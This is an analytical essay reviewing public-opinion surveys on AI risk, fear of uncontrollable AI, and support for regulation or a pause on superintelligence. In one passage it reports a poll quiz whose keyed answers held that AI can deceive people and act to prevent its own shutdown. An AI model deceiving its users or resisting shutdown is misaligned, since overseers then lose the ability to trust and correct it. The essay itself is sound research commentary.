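All these lists treat AI as a single hazard. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, by Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University, divides it into 71 predictions about what AI would do or be in ten years, from being humorous to destroying humanity. A sample of 1,100 people that resembled the German population took part, and each person rated fifteen randomly chosen predictions for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

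The average prediction scored +34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for overall value. People leaned towards believing that humans would lose control of AI (+18.1 for likelihood) and gave this a risk score of 57.2, the eighth highest. Misuse by criminals had the highest risk score, 68.4. People also rated AI that watches people's private lives, determines warfare, judges legal cases or makes political decisions as riskier than a general loss of control.

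The prediction that AI destroys humanity got a risk score of 42.3, below the 48.7 for destroying many jobs. If people had rated only how bad each outcome would be, extinction should have come first. They may have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely (its likelihood score was −19.8), as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents seem to have done. But this cannot be a general rule, since ratings of likelihood and risk were almost unrelated across all 71 predictions (a correlation of 0.15).

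Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how risk and benefit combine into overall value. With the scores as fractions between −1 and 1, and leaving out a small interaction term that was not statistically significant, their result is roughly:

value = 0.01 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit

Losing control of AI had a risk score of 0.57 and a benefit score of −0.24, so the formula gives 0.01 − 0.28 − 0.16 = −0.43, compared with an actual rating of −0.46. AI that drives cars had a risk score of 0.36, but its benefit score of 0.22 almost cancelled it out. The formula gives −0.02, and the actual rating was +0.04.

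The full model accounts for 96.5% of the variation in value between predictions, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the same people gave all the ratings, and a general liking or dislike for an idea could have pushed them all in the same direction. The researchers also averaged the ratings across people, a method that inflated the correlations in the older studies of nuclear power. When they compared people instead of predictions, risk and benefit still accounted for 82% of the variation, though general liking could have affected that result too.

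Brauner and colleagues also asked what AI governance should focus on most. Human control and supervision was the most common answer, at 45.3%, followed by transparency at 13.0%. Dreksler and colleagues describe another German survey, in which researchers asked almost 15,000 adults to name any AI issue that had recently concerned them. Few mentioned ethical issues, but those who did most often raised the need to control AI or questioned whether it can be controlled.

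### Where experts and lay people part

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts about the same 71 predictions. They compared the experts' answers with those of the same 1,100 Germans, so the public figures are not an independent result.

| Rating, −100 to +100 | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
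| Likelihood, all predictions | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk, all predictions | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit, all predictions | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value, all predictions | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Likelihood that humans can no longer control AI | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |

Experts generally expected more from AI than the public did, but they were much less likely to believe it would escape control or destroy humanity. Dreksler and colleagues report a similar pattern from October 2023, when 400 American voters generally rated large-scale AI risks as more likely and more damaging than 120 AI researchers did.

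The experts also gave less weight to risk. Benefit had about three times as much influence as risk on their overall view of AI (0.62 against 0.20) and about twice as much on the public's (0.70 against 0.36). Lay people who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30), so they were more willing to regard AI as both useful and dangerous.

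Of the 119 experts, 62 described themselves as well-informed or as having only basic knowledge, so "expert" is a generous label for some of them. Most worked in Germany, and most were men. Only about 25 experts rated each prediction, so the margin of error is roughly 26 points either way. The 42-point gap on control is larger than that, but many other gaps are not. Brauner and colleagues also caution that both experts and lay people are poor at forecasting technology, so the experts' calm about control is weak evidence that control is not at risk.

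*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 60 people in China with 52 in Germany, recruited through friends, colleagues and relatives. The Chinese participants saw less risk in AI (+3.5 against +18.4) and more benefit (+21.5 against +7.1), and they viewed it favourably overall (+19.7 against −11.9). They gave risk and benefit about equal weight (0.46 and 0.48), whereas the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk, as in the larger German sample.

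Both groups were young and well educated, so their answers are weak evidence about either country as a whole. The results for single predictions are even less reliable, because only about a dozen people per country rated each one. For example, the German participants gave one of their highest risk scores, 83.3, to the prediction that AI would increase social justice, which is probably noise.

### Possible reasons for the low ranking

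Earlier research on risk suggests that people fear a hazard less when it feels familiar and voluntary. These studies didn't measure whether using AI felt voluntary, and the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey on personal control suggests that for most Americans it doesn't. Brauner and colleagues did measure something close to familiarity: how ready people felt to understand and use AI. Germans who felt more ready saw less risk, but the effect was small. Together with age, gender and general readiness for technology, this measure accounted for less than 6% of the differences in perceived risk.

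Familiarity explains the 2018 ranking even less well, because many Americans did not know which of their everyday tools used AI. When Zhang and Dafoe asked 493 people to pick out the technologies that used AI, 64% chose social robots but only 36% chose Google Search, 29% Google Translate and 28% recommendations from Netflix or Amazon. Being comfortable with Google Search gave people no reason to feel reassured about AI if they didn't think of Google Search as AI.

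Benefits may also make AI seem less risky. The German studies found a strong correlation between seeing more benefit in AI and seeing less risk, but this cannot show whether benefits reduce perceived risk, fear makes people overlook benefits, or a general feeling about AI produces both. In the United States, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse, which fits the explanation. But none of these studies changed people's beliefs about the benefits to see whether their view of the risk changed.

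People may also have ranked AI low because no AI disaster came to mind. This is an inference, but the 2018 list fits it fairly well. The three risks people thought most likely were natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather, which are all regularly in the news. Nuclear war tops the extinction lists although it has never caused an extinction, perhaps because people can picture Hiroshima. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a chance to see whether a real event changes opinion.

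There is better evidence that people see AI as a long-term danger. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22% thought so for the next fifty. In 2023–24, the World Economic Forum's respondents, who come from business, government and academia, similarly ranked adverse outcomes of AI low in severity over two years but sixth over ten.

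### AI among voters' priorities in late 2026

The newest comparisons, from just before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, cover voters' priorities rather than disasters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

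These rankings measure something different from the 2018 survey. A voter may put grocery prices first because she pays them every week and expects Congress to act on them, even if she thinks AI is the greater long-term danger. EconoTimes reports a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, so many people who put AI low on a national list still objected strongly to having one nearby.

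## Whether fear of uncontrollable AI predicts support for regulation

In research on nuclear power, dread explained which hazards people wanted regulated much better than it explained which people wanted regulation. Several surveys on AI asked the same respondents about AI's dangers, whom they trust and what the law should do, so we can compare people directly. People who fear AI more tend to want stricter rules, but fear has much less to do with whether they want any rules at all.

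### Risk and trust in the 2023 AIMS survey

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Justin Bullock and colleagues used the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults to build two measures of support. Each is the average of three questions on a 1 to 7 scale. The first covers slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation, and the second covers banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient robots or AIs. Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans, a little above the midpoint of 4.

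Perceived risk was respondents' average agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the US, and future generations. They agreed most with the statement about future generations (5.1) and least with the one about extinction (3.9). Bullock and colleagues also measured trust in government, in AI companies, and in AI systems such as chatbots.

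They then used regression to estimate how closely each measure is associated with support, holding constant the other measures and age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. A coefficient of 0.49 means that someone one standard deviation higher on perceived risk tends to be 0.49 standard deviations higher on support.

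| | Slowing AI, risk left out | Bans, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variation in support accounted for | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

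On the original scale, people one standard deviation more worried about AI were about 0.8 points more favourable to slowing it down and about 1 point more favourable to bans. Both differences are large for opinion research.

Trust in companies no longer predicts opposition to bans after controlling for perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that such trust is linked to opposition mainly because people who trust the companies see less risk.

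People who trust government more tend to be less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tend to trust AI companies. Trust in government predicts more support for a slowdown only after controlling for trust in AI companies and trust in AI systems.

### Where control comes into it

The strongest predictor in this study measures expected harm, since none of the four risk statements mentions control. Technical control appears only in one of the three questions about trust in companies, and any of the three could be producing the link between trust and support for regulation.

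The effect of believing that governments can regulate AI is a little easier to isolate, because Bullock and colleagues reran the analysis without the questions on governments' power to regulate. The coefficient for trust in government fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for slowing AI down and from 0.12 to 0.08 for bans. People who think governments can regulate AI therefore seem somewhat more likely to want them to, as the fatalism prediction implies. However, the effect is small, and the researchers did not estimate it separately.

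Part of the association between perceived risk and support for bans may come from some people's tendency to agree with most survey statements. All four risk statements and all three ban statements are worded so that agreeing indicates worry or support for strict rules. The slowdown measure includes one question worded the opposite way, which partly cancels this tendency, and its association with risk is weaker (0.49 against 0.59). The tendency is unlikely to explain most of the association, since the difference of 0.1 is small compared with the remaining 0.49.

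### Germans who fear that AI will become uncontrollable

A German survey from June 2023 is more directly about control. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the federal government's press office, and asked whether they agreed with statements including one that expressed fear of AI becoming uncontrollable. About 40% strongly agreed with it and 30% somewhat agreed. It's unclear from the statement who would lose control, but technical control is the closest match of the three kinds.

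Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a map of which answers depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each. They ruled out some links in advance, such as an opinion about AI affecting someone's age, and an algorithm learned most of the map from the data. They could then fix one answer and calculate how the probabilities of the others change. The percentages below are estimates from the network and may differ a little from raw counts.

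| View of the EU's AI rules | Share of respondents | Strongly fear uncontrollable AI | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 59.8% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 48.9% | 28.7% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 30.6% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 7.9% | 41.3% | 87.6% |

People who found the EU rules too lax were about twice as likely to strongly fear uncontrollable AI as people who found them appropriate, but the two groups were almost equally likely to want legal requirements. In the network, fear is linked to wanting legal requirements mainly through people's view of the EU rules. The probabilities along that path imply that roughly 91% of those who strongly feared uncontrollable AI wanted legal requirements, compared with 88% of those who strongly rejected the fear.

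This is partly a ceiling effect. Nine in ten respondents wanted legal requirements, so no belief could separate supporters from opponents by very much.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in views on the EU rules and 0.4% of the variance in wanting legal requirements. The first figure can't literally be a share of variance. According to their network's probabilities, between 14% and 48% of people call the rules too lax, depending on how much they fear uncontrollable AI. Differences of that size account for about 9% of the variance in whether someone calls them too lax. Fear is still a better predictor of how strict people want the rules to be than of whether they want any.

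Two other details weaken the study as evidence about control. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation, which was still a proposal in June 2023, so most were judging something they knew little about. People who saw AI as a risk also explained why in their own words, and whether they mentioned losing control, autonomy or freedom had almost no bearing on their view of the EU rules or on whether they wanted legal requirements. Agreeing with a statement about uncontrollable AI may partly express a general unease that people describe differently in their own words.

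### Unpredictable consequences in seven countries

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how predictable AI's consequences are for human society, which is different from how controllable AI is. An engineer may be able to switch off a system without knowing how it will affect the labour market, and job losses may be easy to predict but very hard to stop. The question is closest to "unknown risk" in the older research and does not directly measure any of the three kinds of control.

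The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. A proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose safety proposals over innovation proposals by a margin of 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each.

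People who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than people who thought them predictable, and the same was true of people who saw AI as a risk. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals at random but not the beliefs, so these differences are correlations, like those in the AIMS survey. Respondents also could not choose "no regulation", so the study shows only what kind of rules worried people prefer if there are to be rules.

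A separate question measured agreement that AI "requires regulation". People who found AI unpredictable were very slightly less likely to agree, with a correlation of −0.07. With 14,239 respondents, even a tiny correlation is distinguishable from zero, but this accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation. Pooling the countries may have produced it. Chinese respondents, for example, were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of regulating it, which offsets any tendency for worried people within a country to want more rules.

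Perceived risk had a weak positive correlation with agreement (0.11), compared with 0.60 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI down in the AIMS survey. The relationship was also nonlinear. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the 7-point regulation question than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjusting for country, education and other traits. People who called AI neither scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Some of them may have picked the middle answer to both questions.

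Differences in the outcome questions probably explain much of the gap between the two surveys. Someone who loves AI can easily agree that it needs regulation, as she might say of cars, but is unlikely to support a ban on building better AI. The German results fit this explanation.

### Nobody to complain to

Older European data concern a different worry, that AI will cause harm and nobody will be held responsible. In *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) analysed responses from 7,855 people in ten countries to the November 2019 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Respondents picked their concerns about AI from a list and chose the statement they most agreed with about how to ensure companies develop AI ethically. Of these respondents, 58% chose public policy intervention, and 18% thought the industry could deal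 with the matter itself.

The researchers reported odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. The odds ratio is the odds for people with a given concern divided by the odds for people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the two groups don't differ.

| Concern about AI | Share with the concern | Odds ratio, public policy needed | Odds ratio, industry can handle it |
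|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to complain to if there are problems | 39% | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Unclear who is responsible, for example after a self-driving car accident | 50% | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Discrimination | 44% | 2.09 | 0.85 |

Leaving aside the other factors in the model, the first ratio means that roughly 63% of people worried about having nobody to complain to wanted public intervention, compared with 55% of everyone else. For discrimination, the gap was about twice as large, at 68% compared with 51%. Worry about having nobody to complain to therefore predicts support for public intervention, but less strongly than worry about discrimination.

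In the middle row, concern about unclear responsibility is associated with both answers, which is odd. Wilczek and colleagues conclude that people think either governments or companies can make clear who is responsible, but want governments when nobody can be held to account. Alternatively, people who ticked this concern may have been more engaged with the subject, and so less likely to give another answer such as "don't know".

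Wilczek and colleagues also argue that people worry more about accountability in countries whose cultures are less comfortable with uncertainty. This part of the study is weaker because it treats 7,855 people as independent evidence about national culture, even though the culture index takes only nine different values across the ten countries. The tests therefore probably greatly overstate the statistical significance of the result.

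Having somebody to complain to overlaps with personal control, because it gives a person some power after the harm, and with governability, because it usually depends on a law or an institution that can make a company respond. It has little to do with technical control, since a bank could have complete command of its lending software and still refuse to explain why it turned somebody down. The data were also collected three years before ChatGPT, when few respondents could have had advanced AI in mind.

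### Wanting more say over AI in one's own life

The Pew Research Center's surveys, the best source on personal control, found that in 2025 most US adults felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2025), the share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%, and only 17% were comfortable with the amount they had. Even so, Pew found that 73% would let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day activities, though only 13% would let it help a lot.

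The pattern is similar in medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that in Pew's later survey of 3,488 adults, 53% felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare and 63% wanted more say. White adults (60%) were much more likely to feel this way than Hispanic (40%), Black (43%) or Asian adults (42%). Nearly half of all respondents were unsure whether AI had been used at all, which makes it hard to refuse.

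Age groups in Pew's 2026 survey suggest that people who choose to use AI do not feel better about it. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 63% of all adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, a pace that people cannot influence by choosing whether to use a chatbot.

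These percentages show how common the feeling of powerlessness is, but not whether the people who feel powerless are the ones who want laws, as the theory about wanting a government to restore order predicts. Testing that prediction would require an analysis like the AIMS one, with Pew's question on personal control among the predictors.

### Fear, distrust and the wish for rules

All these studies measured beliefs and policy preferences in the same interview, so they cannot show which came first. The German figures illustrate the problem well. The network estimates that 59.8% of people who found the EU rules too lax strongly feared uncontrollable AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, turns this into a statement about the fearful:

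0.598 × 0.318 / 0.398 = 0.478

Overall, 31.8% of people found the rules too lax, and 39.8% strongly feared uncontrollable AI. Among the strongly fearful, 47.8% found the rules too lax. This association doesn't show which belief influences the other. The network has an arrow from fear to the view of the rules, but for two linked beliefs, an arrow the other way would often fit the data equally well.

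Support for regulation could plausibly cause fear of uncontrollable AI, rather than result from it. People who want to restrain AI companies because the companies threaten their jobs, or because they dislike the owners, have a motive to believe that the companies' products are out of control. Investors who oppose regulation have a motive to believe that engineers have the products under control. If so, the fear would be an argument people adopt to support a position they already hold.

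Distrust could also produce both the fear and the support for regulation. In AIMS, trust in AI systems correlates at −0.43 with perceived risk and at −0.46 with support for slowing AI down. If trust in AI were the only thing connecting risk and support, their correlation would be about 0.20, the product of those two numbers. The actual correlation is 0.60, so by this rough test, trust in AI, at least as AIMS measured it, explains about a third of the link.

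That test covers only the trust that Bullock and colleagues measured, but a broader dislike of technology may influence answers on risk, trust and regulation alike. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults in spring 2021 and found that general risk aversion and scepticism about technology were important drivers of attitudes to AI. The sceptics disliked new technology, doubted its developers' motives and opposed using it to solve social problems. A sceptic might call AI uncontrollable and demand strict laws without either belief causing the other. But the model has the same weakness, since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that broad values shape opinions about AI and never the reverse.

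Randomised experiments can avoid this problem for warnings about control, but hardly for distrust, which people develop over years and researchers cannot assign at random.

Changes in trust within each party offer a rough natural test of whether trust in government drives support for regulation. Pew's figures show that Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans gained some. If that confidence were the main reason for wanting regulation, Democrats should now be much less keen on it than Republicans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on 5,154 adults in summer 2026, describes a similar swap in confidence, yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Trust in government therefore looks like a minor influence. This fits the AIMS coefficients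 of 0.08 to 0.16, which are so small that even a large swing in trust would hardly change support.

Many people also want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt it will do so well. In early 2026, 67% of adults in a Pew survey expressed little or no confidence in government regulation of AI. In the same weeks, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. If both samples represent the country, at least 32% of Americans must hold both views, since the two shares add up to 132%. Similarly, people who doubted that humanity would do enough about climate change still supported climate policies.

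## Polls that ask whether AI should wait until it is proven controllable

The surveys in the previous section measured fear of AI and support for rules separately. Other pollsters have made control a condition of the policy, asking whether companies should hold off on more powerful AI until somebody shows that people can control it. Large majorities of Americans say they should, but it is harder to tell whether they would support a law requiring this, because pollsters rarely define control and often don't mention the drawbacks of waiting.

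### The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that companies can build it safely and controllably. It released a poll on the subject alongside its call for a ban, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online poll of 2,000 US adults that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. The description also mentioned the enormous benefits that supporters expect and the extreme risks that critics fear. When asked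 to judge possible reasons for and against building such systems, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build them, and 66% considered the danger of AI "becoming impossible to control" a good reason not to.

Bryson Gillette then reported how people thought companies should develop superhuman AI and "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks.

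| Preferred approach | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| In between ("ambiguous") | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The 34%, 12% and 11% come from subtracting published figures, so they may be off by a point because of rounding. The remaining 4% or so were probably unsure.

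The institute's headline figure, that 64% want superhuman AI to wait or never to exist, therefore combines people who chose to wait, and would accept superhuman AI if it were proven controllable, with a similar number who chose "never" and would reject it even then. The share choosing "never" is 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, and the share choosing to wait is 6 points lower. Some people may think that nobody could give adequate proof for a system that powerful. Others may object for reasons unrelated to control, such as the power it would give its owners.

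The polls also word the condition differently. In Bryson Gillette's wording, developers should wait until "confirming it can be controlled and made safe". In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the condition is proof in one place and scientific agreement in another. A company could consider a system confirmed safe long before most scientists agreed.

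Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently counted everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including people who were unsure and the 11% who were content with normal business processes. Those 11% arguably support the status quo at least as much as the 5% do.

### Knowledge of AI and the wish to wait

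Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among the 24% who scored high, 72% wanted superhuman AI to wait or never to exist, compared with 49% of the 15% who scored low. This difference doesn't establish that learning about AI makes people cautious.

However, the quiz included questions on whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer to both was yes. Fewer than half of respondents got the deception question right, and even fewer got the shutdown question right. Someone who already suspected the worst of AI would have done well on these questions without knowing much. The score therefore partly measures doubts about technical control, which may be why it predicts wanting to wait.

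People who considered themselves knowledgeable were less cautious. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of those who used AI daily. They may know more about what AI is good for, or be more likely to work in the industry.

Most respondents (67%) thought somebody would develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought technical obstacles or the government would prevent it. Since 64% wanted it delayed until it was proven controllable, or never developed, at least 31% must have wanted this while expecting somebody to develop it. Some of them may have expected the proof to come first. But half of all respondents thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, so there was not much confidence that anybody would insist on proof.

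### The institute's campaign wording

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters on its own campaign principles. Its *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with banning the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and most scientists think it would be safe and controllable. Another 9% disagreed, and 24% were not sure.

Vaguer principles got more agreement, and fewer people were unsure about them. For example, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 14% were not sure. People seem to hesitate more when the principle names something the law would forbid. The principle on superintelligence also combined two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, so people who wanted scientists to decide without a popular vote had no answer that matched their view.

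### Two questions about pace, 22 points apart

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the exact wording of five polls from autumn 2026 about the speed of AI development. Quinnipiac University and CBS News/YouGov asked what AI companies should do, while the Associated Press/NORC, The Economist/YouGov and Fox News asked only whether AI was moving too fast.

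| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | What people judged | Too fast, slow down or stop | Current pace | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What companies should do about "powerful AI systems" | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% | 37% | 7% |
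| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 33% | 6% |

Quinnipiac let respondents choose to stop or slow AI development "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS News offered stopping and slowing without that condition. The results differ by 22 points, and sampling error accounts for only about 4 points either way.

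Most of the gap comes from people who chose to stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop and 47% wanted them to slow down, compared with 12% and 43% in the CBS News poll. We would expect this if the condition made the difference, because "stop development" sounds more permanent than stopping until somebody can check for safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not to stop it, but Quinnipiac's figures would not support such a confident headline.

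But the polls differ in other ways too:

- Quinnipiac asked about powerful AI systems, while CBS News asked about AI research and development in general, which includes things like medical research that few people want to stop.
- Quinnipiac began interviewing six days after CBS News finished, during a month when company leaders and the president were arguing in public about a slowdown.
- YouGov questions people online. Quinnipiac's release mentions answers that respondents volunteered, which suggests that interviewers read the questions aloud, and people may be less willing to sound careless about safety when talking to somebody.
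- Both polls also asked about AI harming people, and answers about pace could depend on whether those questions came first.

AP-NORC's poll removes one of these differences, because it ran on almost the same days as Quinnipiac's and also sampled all adults. In AP-NORC's poll, 35% thought AI was developing at about the right speed or not fast enough. That 35% and Quinnipiac's 77% add up to 112%, so if both samples represent the country, at least about 12% of Americans didn't think AI was developing too fast but would still slow or stop it until somebody could evaluate its safety. Each poll's margin of error is about 3 points, so the true minimum could be several points lower or higher. These people may see the condition as a reasonable precaution rather than a complaint about the pace.

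None of these five polls included the words about safety for only a random half of its sample, which would have shown how much the condition affects answers. Quinnipiac's condition, "until their safety can be evaluated", is also weak, because it would be met even if evaluators found a system dangerous.

The other three questions measure impressions of speed rather than policy preferences. Somebody may think that AI is moving too fast without wanting a policy to slow it down. Fox News asked about the "use" of AI, which could bring to mind chatbots in schools more than research on superintelligence. YouGov's question for The Economist mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", which may have pushed some people towards "too quickly", although 21% still answered that the pace was about right.

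### What "under human control" leaves open

AP-NORC also asked how important it was for the US government to pursue various goals on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Almost as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between human control and the other goals.

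AP-NORC's question does not specify which humans should have control. A chatbot that obeys only its owner, or a weapon that obeys only a dictator, is under human control. The question also does not distinguish between having a person approve each decision and being able to switch a system off, or specify what the government should do, which could range from funding research to banning superintelligence. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, recalled the robots in *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He was talking about personal control, which a government could fail to give him even if engineers fully controlled every system.

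Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a February poll for a technology think tank, found that 79% thought a person should always make the final decision to use lethal force. This is about the same share as in the AP-NORC poll, but lawmakers can learn much more from it because the question is more specific. It states the decision and who should make it, and it would be clear if an army broke such a rule.

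### Opposition to superintelligence without the condition

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a newer Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters from the end of September 2026. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. 58% of respondents opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if companies did.

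The 61% figure is one of the clearest measures of beliefs about technical control, because it concerns superintelligence specifically. Although the two figures are close, the published totals don't show whether the people who expect humans to lose control are the same people who oppose building superintelligence. The overlap between the two groups could be anywhere from 19% to 58% of voters.

The 58% is also hard to compare with the 64% from 2025, when respondents were adults rather than registered voters and could choose to wait for proof. Only 30% chose "never" in 2025, so most people who would have chosen to wait may have said they opposed superintelligence when they had to take a side. Opposition may also have grown over the year.

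### An experiment on safeguards for AI itself

Only one of the studies here randomly assigned people to receive different information about safeguards. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked people to imagine that, ten years later, they worked at a technology company and believed its most advanced AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. They told one group that the company had safeguards, told another that it had none, and told a third nothing about safeguards. They then asked everyone whether they supported the project.

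| Information about safeguards | Public support | AI researchers' support |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 56% |
| Nothing mentioned | 42% | 54% |
| No safeguards | 21% | 22% |

The safeguards were meant to reduce the likelihood that the model would have negative or painful experiences, not to protect people from it. The result therefore doesn't show that the public will accept powerful AI once it is controllable. It also measures support for a company's project rather than for a law.

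Telling people that there were no safeguards halved public support, while telling them that there were some made a difference too small to distinguish from chance with about 250 people in each group. People who were told nothing about safeguards may have assumed that a responsible company would have them. Or the warning may have introduced a worry that had not occurred to people, that the AI might suffer. If people respond the same way to safeguards against losing control, which nobody has tested here, reassurance from companies would gain them little support and news of missing safeguards would lose them a lot.

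In the same survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now to prevent potential risks and harms from AI with subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues note that this question did not specify what the risks were or who faced them. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban such AI, and 41% disagreed.

### Agreeing with a condition and supporting a law

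In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reported that 82% of likely voters thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", while 8% disagreed. People who agree can expect different results from this condition, depending on whether they believe such AI can be controlled, which the question does not measure. The head of an AI company who is sure his engineers will be able to control it would expect no delay, while a neighbour who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence would expect a permanent ban. The two would probably disagree about any bill that Congress wrote to put the condition into practice.

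Some of the other statements in these polls are hard to oppose. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Its researchers acknowledge that the question named no mechanism, and list options ranging from controlling the supply of chips to cutting the power to data centres. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a poll in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. With agreement that high, the answers can't be used to distinguish supporters of one law from supporters of another.

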